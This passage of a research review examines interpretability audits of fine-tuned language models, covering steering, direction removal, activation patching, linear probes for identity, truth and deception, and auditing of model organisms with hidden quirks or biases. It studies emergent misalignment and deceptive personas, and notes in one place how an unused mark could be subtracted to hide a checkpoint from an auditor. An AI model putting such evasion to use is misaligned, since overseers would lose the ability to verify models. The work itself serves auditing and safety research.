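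A direction that changes one model's answers can have no effect in a closely related model. Adding the direction to the original instruction-tuned model produced no misaligned answers out of 800, and neither did adding a random vector. A persona vector built by Chen and colleagues' method, added at the same length, produced 11.5 per cent misaligned answers. The same kind of direction had worked in the raw base model and in a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but did not test, that the direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model that do not represent misalignment in its parent.

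Whether a direction affects behaviour also depends on how researchers define it. The successful vectors came from contrasts in behaviour, such as misaligned against aligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt built directions from the text of the training sets instead, none produced more misalignment than a random vector. An identity probe contrasts checkpoints. Directions from such contrasts can affect behaviour, since Minder and colleagues' offsets made fine-tuned models write more like their training data, but a direction that separates checkpoints does not necessarily do so.

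### Eighteen refusals at every strength

In *Who Do You Think You Are?*, Canivel ran a steering test on the corporate-identity direction. The direction came from layer 3, where the probe had labelled every held-out row correctly. Canivel added the SafeFirst direction to the base model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, at strengths of −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The model refused 18 of 30 borderline requests at every strength. The paper concludes that the direction does not cause the refusals, and calls it "a monitoring target, not an intervention target".

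That may be true, but very weak steering or a faulty program would also produce an unchanged count. Suppose the model samples its responses at random, always treats 24 of the requests the same way, and refuses each of the other six half the time. Even if steering did nothing, all seven runs would give the same total only about once in 2,700 attempts. If the model instead always picks the most probable token, an unchanged total is unsurprising, because weak steering may not change a single word. The total could also hide changes, since the 18 requests refused at one strength may not be the same 18 refused at another.

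A strength of 2 can be large or small, depending on how the vector is scaled. If the vector has length 1 and a typical activation has length 200, a strength of 2 is 1 per cent of the activation's length, one sixth of the largest relative strength that Gilg and colleagues used. If the vector is the unscaled difference between SafeFirst and the base model, a strength of 1 already reproduces the average shift from fine-tuning, and the null result is much more informative. A programming error could also mean that the vector has no effect at any strength, for example if the code changes a copy of the activation that later layers never receive.

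Four checks would distinguish these explanations.

| Check | No causal role | Push too weak | Failed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the probe to the steered activations | Its score moves a long way | Its score moves slightly | Its score does not move |
| Compare next-token probabilities with the unsteered run | They change about as much as with a random vector | They change very slightly | They are identical to the last digit |
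| Use the same code to add a vector that reliably changes refusals | Refusals change | Refusals change only at higher strengths | Refusals do not change |
| Raise the strength a great deal | The text breaks down before refusals respond more than to a random vector | Refusals change while the text is still coherent | Nothing changes |

If the intervention passed these checks, the result would still apply only to refusals in the base model. The direction might have an effect in the SafeFirst copy, just as the misalignment direction had an effect in only some of Drake and Eberstadt's models. It might also affect behaviour that Canivel did not score, such as how the model introduces itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues applied the same steering to models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they made risky choices (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence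 in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026). Across four models, largely separate directions changed the answers and the choices. Tests of a corporate identity direction should therefore measure its effect on self-description separately from its effect on refusals.

*Who Do You Think You Are?* attributes SafeFirst's extra refusals to weight changes spread over many layers, but steering the base model cannot establish this. Steering shows at most that one direction at one layer is not enough to produce refusals. The SafeFirst copy could still depend on that direction.

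### Removing the direction

To test for dependence, the researcher removes the direction from the model that shows the behaviour. With u as the direction scaled to length 1, she replaces each activation with

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

which fixes the component along u at a constant m. For the SafeFirst copy, m should be the base model's average component along u. Setting m to zero is common, but if the component is normally far from zero, this creates activations unlike any the model has processed, and the behaviour may change for that reason alone.

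Removing a random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fair control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the vector subtracted to remove the probe's direction. Researchers can vary the strength of the removal by multiplying the subtracted vector by 0.25, 0.5 and so on. They should also fit a new probe to the altered activations. If this probe can still predict the label, the information survives in other directions, and the model may be using those. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component, so removing it at several layers at once can help.

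Drake and Eberstadt ran such a test on a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 21 per cent of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from the most effective group of layers reduced this to 10 per cent without making the text less coherent. A matched random control left the rate near 22 per cent. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code models did not help either, so the model depended on a direction particular to its own training. However, about half of the misalignment remained. Removing the direction from every layer reduced the rate to 3 per cent but made the text less coherent.

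Steering and removal experiments can lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses a vector. The persona vector built with Chen and colleagues' method caused misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt added it to other models, but removing it from the medical model left 27 per cent of the answers misaligned. Adding a vector can cause a behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

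In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3 to 6 per cent without the persona. Truth probes, which are linear probes for whether a statement is true, also shifted towards "true" on these statements. However, the study found that the probe direction follows the persona closely and has little to do with the answers, so the shift doesn't show that the persona changes the answers by changing what the model treats as true.

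Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. For example, if the persona raised affirmations from 5 to 65 per cent, the largest reduction would leave them at about 57 per cent. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from a LoRA adapter instead of a prompt.

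Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these four model families but less sure of the mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes. The persona could work through information about truth that remains in another form after the removal. Ghosh proposes instead that some other feature at the answer position carries the persona's influence. In either case, the probe's direction is a poor guide to how the model produces its answer.

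Even the shift in the probe's output needs a control, because a persona might move every statement towards "true". The related study *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares false statements that the historical figure would have believed with others on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Only a difference in the shift between the two groups can reflect the persona's beliefs.

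### Swapping activations between runs

Steering and removal both need a direction in advance. Swapping, which researchers call activation patching, does not. The researcher runs both ferry copies on the same text and stores the Norvane copy's activations at one layer. She then runs the Pelluma copy again, replaces its activations at that layer with the stored ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If y is the log-probability of introducing itself as Norvane's assistant, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

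(y_swap − y_P) / (y_N − y_P)

where y_P and y_N come from the two copies without any swap. A share near 1 means that the swapped activations are enough to produce the difference, and a share near 0 means that they are not. To test the probe's direction alone, she swaps only the component along it:

h_P + (u·h_N − u·h_P)u

If the full swap transfers the introduction and this smaller one does not, the model uses something at that layer that the probe did not find.

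One control adds a random vector of the same length as h_N − h_P, to measure the effect of disturbing the activations at all. Another swaps in activations from a second, independently trained Pelluma copy, to measure the effect of changing the training run but not the company. Swapping a growing fraction of the difference, or swapping one token at a time, varies the strength of the intervention.

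This test also has unusually good checks on whether the program works. Swapping a copy's own activations back into it must leave the output unchanged. When both runs use the same weights and differ only in the prompt, swapping every token's activation at one layer must reproduce the other run's next-token probabilities exactly, because the later layers receive nothing else. (The prompts must have the same number of tokens.)

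A full swap between two different checkpoints may not transfer everything. The base model refused 60 per cent of the borderline requests, and SafeFirst refused 86.7 per cent. Suppose the researcher puts SafeFirst's layer-3 activations for all tokens into the base model. If the base model's refusal rate rises to SafeFirst's level, the changes in the first few layers are enough to produce the higher rate. If it stays at 60 per cent, the adapter's later layers must contribute, which would be direct evidence for Canivel's claim about distributed changes. However, 30 requests are too few to measure a partial effect well.

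Gilg and colleagues used swaps to find where the model chooses between tasks. The token ending the user's turn, where they had fitted their probe, mattered most in the middle layers, so the information at that token contributes to the choice.

### A word that the reader stops naming

A model can lose the ability to express information that a probe still finds in it. In the guessing-game study, this happened to the activation oracles, which were adapted copies of Qwen3-8B that answered questions about activations added at their layer 18. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on activations from a "leaf" copy to become especially good at recognising the word "leaf".

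Instead, oracles did worst when they had trained on a copy with the same secret word. On cooperative copies trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the base model's activations named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35 per cent for those trained on a copy with the same word. When a copy had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf and moon oracles each gave their own word a low probability and the other word a much higher one. The problem therefore came from the oracle's training rather than the model under study.

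Bersia and Gaintseva then probed the oracles themselves. At layer 33, on activations from hints, a five-way probe identified the secret word 93.0 per cent of the time in the leaf oracle and 94.3 per cent in the oracle trained on the base model. But only one oracle could produce the word. When they passed the activations from cooperative "leaf" copies through each oracle's own output step, the median rank of "leaf" among the possible tokens was 3rd in one oracle and 8,788th in the other.

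The probe scores alone do not prove that the oracle still contained the word, because the training and test data again both included activations from all ten game-playing copies. An intervention by Bersia and Gaintseva provides better evidence. They disabled the adapters of the leaf oracle and the other oracles in one range of layers at a time. Disabling the adapters in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word most consistently, whereas disabling them in early layers did not restore the word. The oracle must therefore have received enough information about the word for its other layers to express it.

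### When does a state count as a representation?

Philosophers have long connected representation with information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. A checkpoint's mark carries information about its training run in the same way, so on this view a good probe is already relevant evidence of representation. But for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Representations can be false, so they cannot simply be information of this kind.

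Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the further requirements into experiments. The first condition, information, needs only a successful probe. If Z is the label, H(Z) its entropy and L the probe's average loss on new data, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

With two equally common ferry companies, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations contain at least 0.8 bits about the label. This bound holds for the distribution that the test rows represent, so the earlier questions about held-out checkpoints also apply.

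The second condition, use, requires that the model perform worse after an intervention that removes information about the label. The intervention must make the label less certain to every probe that could plausibly decode it the way the rest of the model does, though Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify. It must also leave information about other properties intact. In Harding's example, a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural also scrambles information about sentence structure, a wrong verb does not show that the model used the information about number. Similarly, removing the Norvane direction might also remove information about the topic of boats, so a researcher would need to confirm that the predictions of probes for topic, language and tone stay the same.

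The third condition is that the state can be wrong. To test this, the researcher moves the activation towards the correct label, again leaving other information unchanged, and checks whether a poor answer improves. Suppose a system prompt tells the Norvane copy to act as Pelluma's assistant, but the copy keeps quoting Norvane's timetable. If its activations still indicate Norvane, and moving them towards Pelluma makes it quote the correct timetable, the state misrepresented the role. The test makes sense only if the state represents a role, because a mark left by the training run cannot be wrong.

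TokenMax, another of Canivel's fine-tuned models, shows why the choice of label matters. With its system prompt, it said that TokenMax Inc. had trained it. Without the prompt, but with the same weights, it introduced itself as Gemma. A probe for the company role should therefore change its prediction when the prompt is removed, while a probe for the adapter should not. In a comparable test, Gilg and colleagues' preference probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones by 4.52 under the Assistant persona, but harmful ones above harmless by 1.15 under the evil persona. A probe on a separate text-encoding model, given the same conversations, did not reverse its ranking, so the conversations' wording is a less likely explanation for the reversal.

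*Representation in large language models* omits the third condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a narrow task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for beliefs and instead proposes accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Coherence means that related judgements fit together, so the activations should not indicate that the model is both Norvane's assistant and Pelluma's. Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, so the same direction should indicate the company role whether the subject is timetables or poetry.

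These accounts agree that the model must use what the probe reads, and identity probes have rarely passed a test of this. The preference vector and the misalignment direction did much better on such tests, but neither came from a probe for a company or a checkpoint. A model can also learn to use the information later, as when further training enabled Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model to name an alias's training stage.

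### Detection without use

A mark that the model never uses can still be good evidence of where the model came from. An auditor checking whether a supplier has replaced one known checkpoint with another needs only the first of Harding's conditions. Canivel's proposal to monitor the layer-3 direction is reasonable for this purpose. It is much weaker for monitoring behaviour, because recognising the SafeFirst adapter does not show whether the model will refuse a particular request.

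A mark that the model doesn't use is also easy to hide. If no later computation depends on a constant offset, a supplier can subtract it at the layer the auditor inspects without changing the model's answers. A direction that the model's behaviour depends on offers more protection, because removing it would also change the behaviour.

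## Does a probe built on laboratory fine-tunes work on other models?

An auditor usually has to examine models that someone else trained with methods and data she did not choose. The weights of a fitted probe apply only to models that share a base model. A probe for Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights and cannot process an activation from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates. Even if two models have equal width, there is no reason to expect them to use their coordinates in the same way if they were pretrained separately. For a new base model, the auditor has to train new model organisms and fit a new probe. She can try the old probe on another checkpoint of the same base model, but it may rely on a mark that depends on how the model was fine-tuned.

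### Seven ways to train the same quirk

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking, recommending Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Some models learned from example responses, some from synthetic documents, and some from preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Each method was used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six variants. In a seventh, meant to be more realistic, the quirk made up less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs in OLMo's ordinary training.

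They matched the variants of each quirk so that each showed the quirk about equally often. The OLMo submarine models, for example, mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 per cent of responses to relevant prompts. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which estimates how later layers would transform a vector before turning it into tokens. They did not test a trained linear probe, but steering and the two lenses used the average activation difference from a reference model, so the results show how much the content of that difference depends on training.

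The answer depends heavily on how the models were trained. The realistic training method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. The ranking of the other training methods changed from quirk to quirk and often between OLMo and Gemma. Replacing the submarine data with synthetic data made the quirk harder to identify, although the models mentioned submarines about as often. Three different orderings of the baking data gave similar scores, so random variation in data order is unlikely to explain these differences. The similar scores are less reassuring for a probe, because two runs can be equally easy to interpret and still have offsets that point in different directions.

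Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's responses, using a different base model for each student than for its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models, 16.3 per cent in students, and 5.6 per cent in students of DPO-trained teachers. The rates may be lower for students because they learn the quirk from responses in the teacher's ordinary style and never pick up the unnatural style of the original training texts. A probe fitted on ferry copies trained on Norvane documents might fail for the same reason on a copy that learned the same role from another model's conversations.

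Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 between its performance and their scores on the MMLU exam questions. In their own models with medical biases, the relationship depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their chat quality, but more in racially biased models that had kept more medical knowledge. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction for damage. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a collection of deceptive models that were too toy-like for its author to expect the results to transfer even to current frontier models.

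### Mixing in ordinary text

If narrow training data causes the offset, broader data should weaken it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with increasing amounts of ordinary web text. They averaged the results over three facts for each of three small models.

| False-fact documents to web texts | Web texts added | Effect on the trace |
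|---|---|---|
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | Much weaker, and at baseline in the Llama model |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | The auditing agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | Steering close to baseline in all three models, with some relevant tokens left in Qwen |

Adding unrelated text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The effect was largest in the Llama model, where the trace had also disappeared fastest, and much smaller in the other two. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while the model still learns the intended property.

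Szablewski and colleagues found no such reliable benefit at a ratio of 1:1. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the activation oracle's score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of false-fact documents and let the strength of the belief vary, whereas Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour and let the amount of quirk data vary. For example, one mixed baking model saw about 6,750 quirk examples, while its unmixed counterpart saw 2,688. Part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues found may therefore have come from weaker learning.

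Checkpoints with a weaker readable trace are not necessarily harder for a probe to tell apart. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes were almost always right, even though half of the fine-tuned copies had been trained on mixed data. Wang, Bau and Wallace even found that mixing in chat data made their models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the base model.

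They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the base model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_m

Merging at strength q multiplies a LoRA adapter's added weights by q. In a model that had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the rate of biased answers was 72 per cent at q = 1 and no lower at q = 0.8. The offset shrinks roughly in proportion to q, so two copies that were 4 standard deviations apart at q = 1 would be 3.2 apart at q = 0.8, and the best possible accuracy of a probe would fall only from 98 to 95 per cent. Merging at q = 0.8 would make the model more natural, but a probe could still detect it.

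### Whether probes survive fine-tuning

An auditor may want to reuse a probe for some other property, such as truth, after a developer has fine-tuned the model. In *When role playing do models believe what they say*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. They fitted a truth probe to the original model, using 800 true and 800 false statements. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 30 personas, such as Charles Darwin and Sherlock Holmes, on 300 questions with in-character answers, and fitted a new truth probe to each persona model. The new probes had an average cross-validated accuracy of 0.962, and their weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe's.

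They then used a two-by-two design to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the probe. For each persona, both probes scored 14,400 statements on both models, at layer 30. The table gives the average score before conversion to a probability. A negative score means "false".

| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

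Fine-tuning the model lowered scores by 0.320 on average, and retraining the probe lowered them by 0.395. Fine-tuning lowered the original probe's scores by 0.351 and the retrained probe's by 0.289, an interaction of only 0.062. This difference should have been larger if the retrained probes had detected a change that the original probe missed. For Darwin, the two probes also ranked the statements almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). The shift still matters for a fixed threshold, because a statement that the original probe rated 50 per cent likely to be true would fall to about 41 per cent after an average shift.

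The cosine of 0.97 probably overstates the stability, because both probes were trained on the same statements and so share some sampling error. The cosine also depends on the layer. The study contrasts 0.97 with much lower values (0.35, 0.49 and 0.58 in three models) after training that caused emergent misalignment. But the 0.58, for the same Llama model, comes from layer 56, where persona fine-tuning gave 0.82. Open Character Training, a more intensive method that uses preference pairs and the character's descriptions of itself, gave 0.40. Some kinds of fine-tuning can therefore change a truth probe's direction substantially, and a test at one layer may not reveal it.

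An old probe can give poor results on a newly trained model even when its direction still works. Sturgeon and colleagues compared how much character training raised the truth scores of falsehoods a historical figure had believed and of falsehoods the figure would have rejected. They set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. With the original probe and scale, the believed falsehoods rose by 0.04 more than the others at layer 56. When they kept the probe's direction but measured the two averages again on the trained model, the difference was 0.39. An auditor with some labelled statements could make the same correction without fitting a new probe.

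A change in text format can impair a probe more than fine-tuning does. When statements appeared inside a chat template, the original probe did no better than chance at distinguishing true from false ones at layers 24 to 30, even though persona fine-tuning had barely changed the probe's direction at layer 30. At layer 56, it still distinguished them with an AUC of 0.92.

These results do not carry over to identity probes. A truth probe is trained to detect something the model represented before fine-tuning, and it works best if differences between checkpoints do not affect it. The Norvane probe is trained to detect a difference that fine-tuning introduced, so the original model had no direction for it that fine-tuning could preserve.

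### New questions and persona coordinates

Zolfaghari's probes for models trained on right or wrong answers transferred well to exam questions but did little better than chance on reworded ones. The questions were reworded by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back, and within each model the three AUCs differed by less than 0.02. If wording were the main cause, replacing a few words should lower the AUC less than restructuring whole sentences. The uniform drop fits better with a change common to all three tests, such as the possible difference in adapters that Zolfaghari mentions.

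Part of the probes' near-perfect score on the original questions came from differences between the correct and incorrect texts. When Zolfaghari applied the same procedure to the models before fine-tuning, the AUC was already between 0.72 and 0.84. Each of these tests used a single set of weights, so the probe could not have been detecting a difference between checkpoints.

A probe may transfer better if it cannot use every detail of its training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this idea in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* with probes for deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as an archivist, and its default persona. For each persona, they averaged the layer 14 activations over responses to ten questions. They then used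 principal component analysis to find the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ along which these averages varied most. They did the same with five sycophantic and five critical personas.

The probe receives only the three projections of an activation h onto these directions:

s = a₁(u₁·h) + a₂(u₂·h) + a₃(u₃·h) + b

This is still a linear probe, with w = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of 3,073. It can fit every possible labelling of at most four points, by Cover's formula, so it has little capacity to memorise a dataset.

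Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested them on the others. The training sets had 84 to 599 examples and the test sets 22 to 201. Persona coordinates raised the AUC for most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred worst. They lowered it for some pairs on which ordinary probes already did well, including some whose training and test sets came from the same dataset. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups, and coordinates built from both sets of personas improved transfer between deception and sycophancy.

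Individual results are uncertain, since an AUC of 0.75 on 22 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.11. The ordinary probes may also have been at a disadvantage, because Mahadik and Skapars neither standardised the activations nor tuned the penalty. Some of the gain might disappear with a stronger penalty on all 3,072 coordinates.

The tests of transfer between datasets used models whose weights did not change, but the same idea could be useful for fine-tuned models. The researcher could have the base model play the assistants of many companies, derive a few directions from its activations, and train her ferry probe only on coordinates along those directions. If the accidental part of a run's offset pointed in a random direction, three such coordinates would retain on average only 0.1 per cent of its squared length. The probe could then rely much less on run signatures, but it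 would work only if the fine-tuned copies expressed the company role along the same directions as the prompted model.

### Models outside the known classes

Suppose an auditor applies the ferry probe to a copy trained for a third operator, Tavrell. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the probe has to favour Norvane or Pelluma or give them equal probability. If the Tavrell copy's offset produces a sum of s = 4, the probe will classify the copy as Norvane with 98 per cent confidence. Rejecting uncertain predictions won't help, because the probability depends only on which side of the boundary the activation is on and how far away it is, not on whether it resembles any Norvane activation in the training data.

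This probably matters in practice. Zolfaghari's probes could almost perfectly separate two adapters trained on unrelated data, so an unfamiliar checkpoint will probably have distinctive activations too. Those two adapters would make a good test of the honesty probe because neither belongs to its "honest" or "dishonest" class, yet the probe would have to assign each activation to one of them.

Recognising that a model belongs to no known class is called open-set detection. One approach is to measure the distance from an activation h to the average μ_k of each known class,

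d_k² = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

and abstain if even the smallest distance is too large. With 3,584 independent coordinates, d² for a genuine member of the class averages 3,584 and has a standard deviation of about 85. Now take a Tavrell copy that differs from the Norvane copy by 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate. A probe that knew the right direction could separate the two with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The distance test does not know the direction, and the offset adds only 36 to d², less than half a standard deviation. The best threshold would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

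When the auditor averages over 100 independent prompts, the corresponding shift is about 3,600 and easy to detect, but a second Norvane run may differ from the first by just as much. She needs a threshold that accepts new runs of known personas and rejects new personas, so she must set it using complete runs of both kinds that she did not use to fit the probe. If two Norvane runs are as far apart as Norvane and Tavrell, no distance threshold will work, and she will need coordinates that leave out the differences between runs.

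### When altered models are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe detects 99 per cent of altered models, falsely flags 1 per cent of unaltered ones, and one model in 200 is altered. Among 20,000 models:

| | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 19,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 199 |

Only 99 of the 298 alarms are correct, or 33 per cent. In general, if a fraction π of models are altered, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is

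πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In a balanced laboratory test (π = 0.5), 99 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. When only one model in 200 is altered, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,800 for even 90 per cent of alarms to be correct.

Laboratory studies rarely have enough models to establish a false-alarm rate this low. If a probe raises no false alarms on 20 independent unaltered checkpoints, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,800 would take roughly 5,400 unaltered checkpoints with no false alarms. Using more prompts per checkpoint would not reduce that number.

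A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If such a test had the same error rates and were run only on the 298 flagged models, it would leave about 98 true alarms and two false ones. Running the same probe again on new prompts would help much less, because an offset that caused a false alarm once will probably cause one again. The second test should use different evidence, such as the model's behaviour.

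### Audits without labelled checkpoints

Methods that describe activations in words do not need examples of each class. Minder and colleagues' agent, which worked from the activation offset, identified the general topic of training for most of their organisms. It could have recognised the Tavrell copy as a ferry company's assistant even if nobody had listed Tavrell as an option. Activation oracles scored 41.1 per cent in Szablewski and colleagues' study, well below the near-perfect scores of probes, but they had a harder task because they had to produce the answer themselves rather than choose from a short list.

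These methods also work less well on models unlike the usual model organisms. The activation oracles' score fell by more than half on distilled models. Minder and colleagues found a weaker trace that was only partly detectable in vision-language models adapted to particular domains. The best results in both studies relied on a reference model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Wang, Bau and Wallace compared several tools in a more realistic setting. They gave versions of Llama-3.1-8B one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The agent could question each model and, in some audits, also use the Jacobian lens, steering towards honesty, or features extracted from the activations. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the agent's success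 had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning was already an effective audit for some of these models.

None of these audits measured how often the method would flag an ordinary model. Minder and colleagues' agent had to describe a training objective in every case, so, like a probe without an abstain option, it could not report finding nothing. Wang, Bau and Wallace's agent could report that a model had no bias, but all 163 models had one. Szablewski and colleagues came closest when they checked models trained on one quirk for signs of the other two, and activation oracles rarely produced a false match. However, that test measured false alarms only for quirks named in advance. An auditor who does not know what to look for might treat any odd description as a warning, and estimating how often that happens would require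 running the same audit on many ordinary fine-tuned models.
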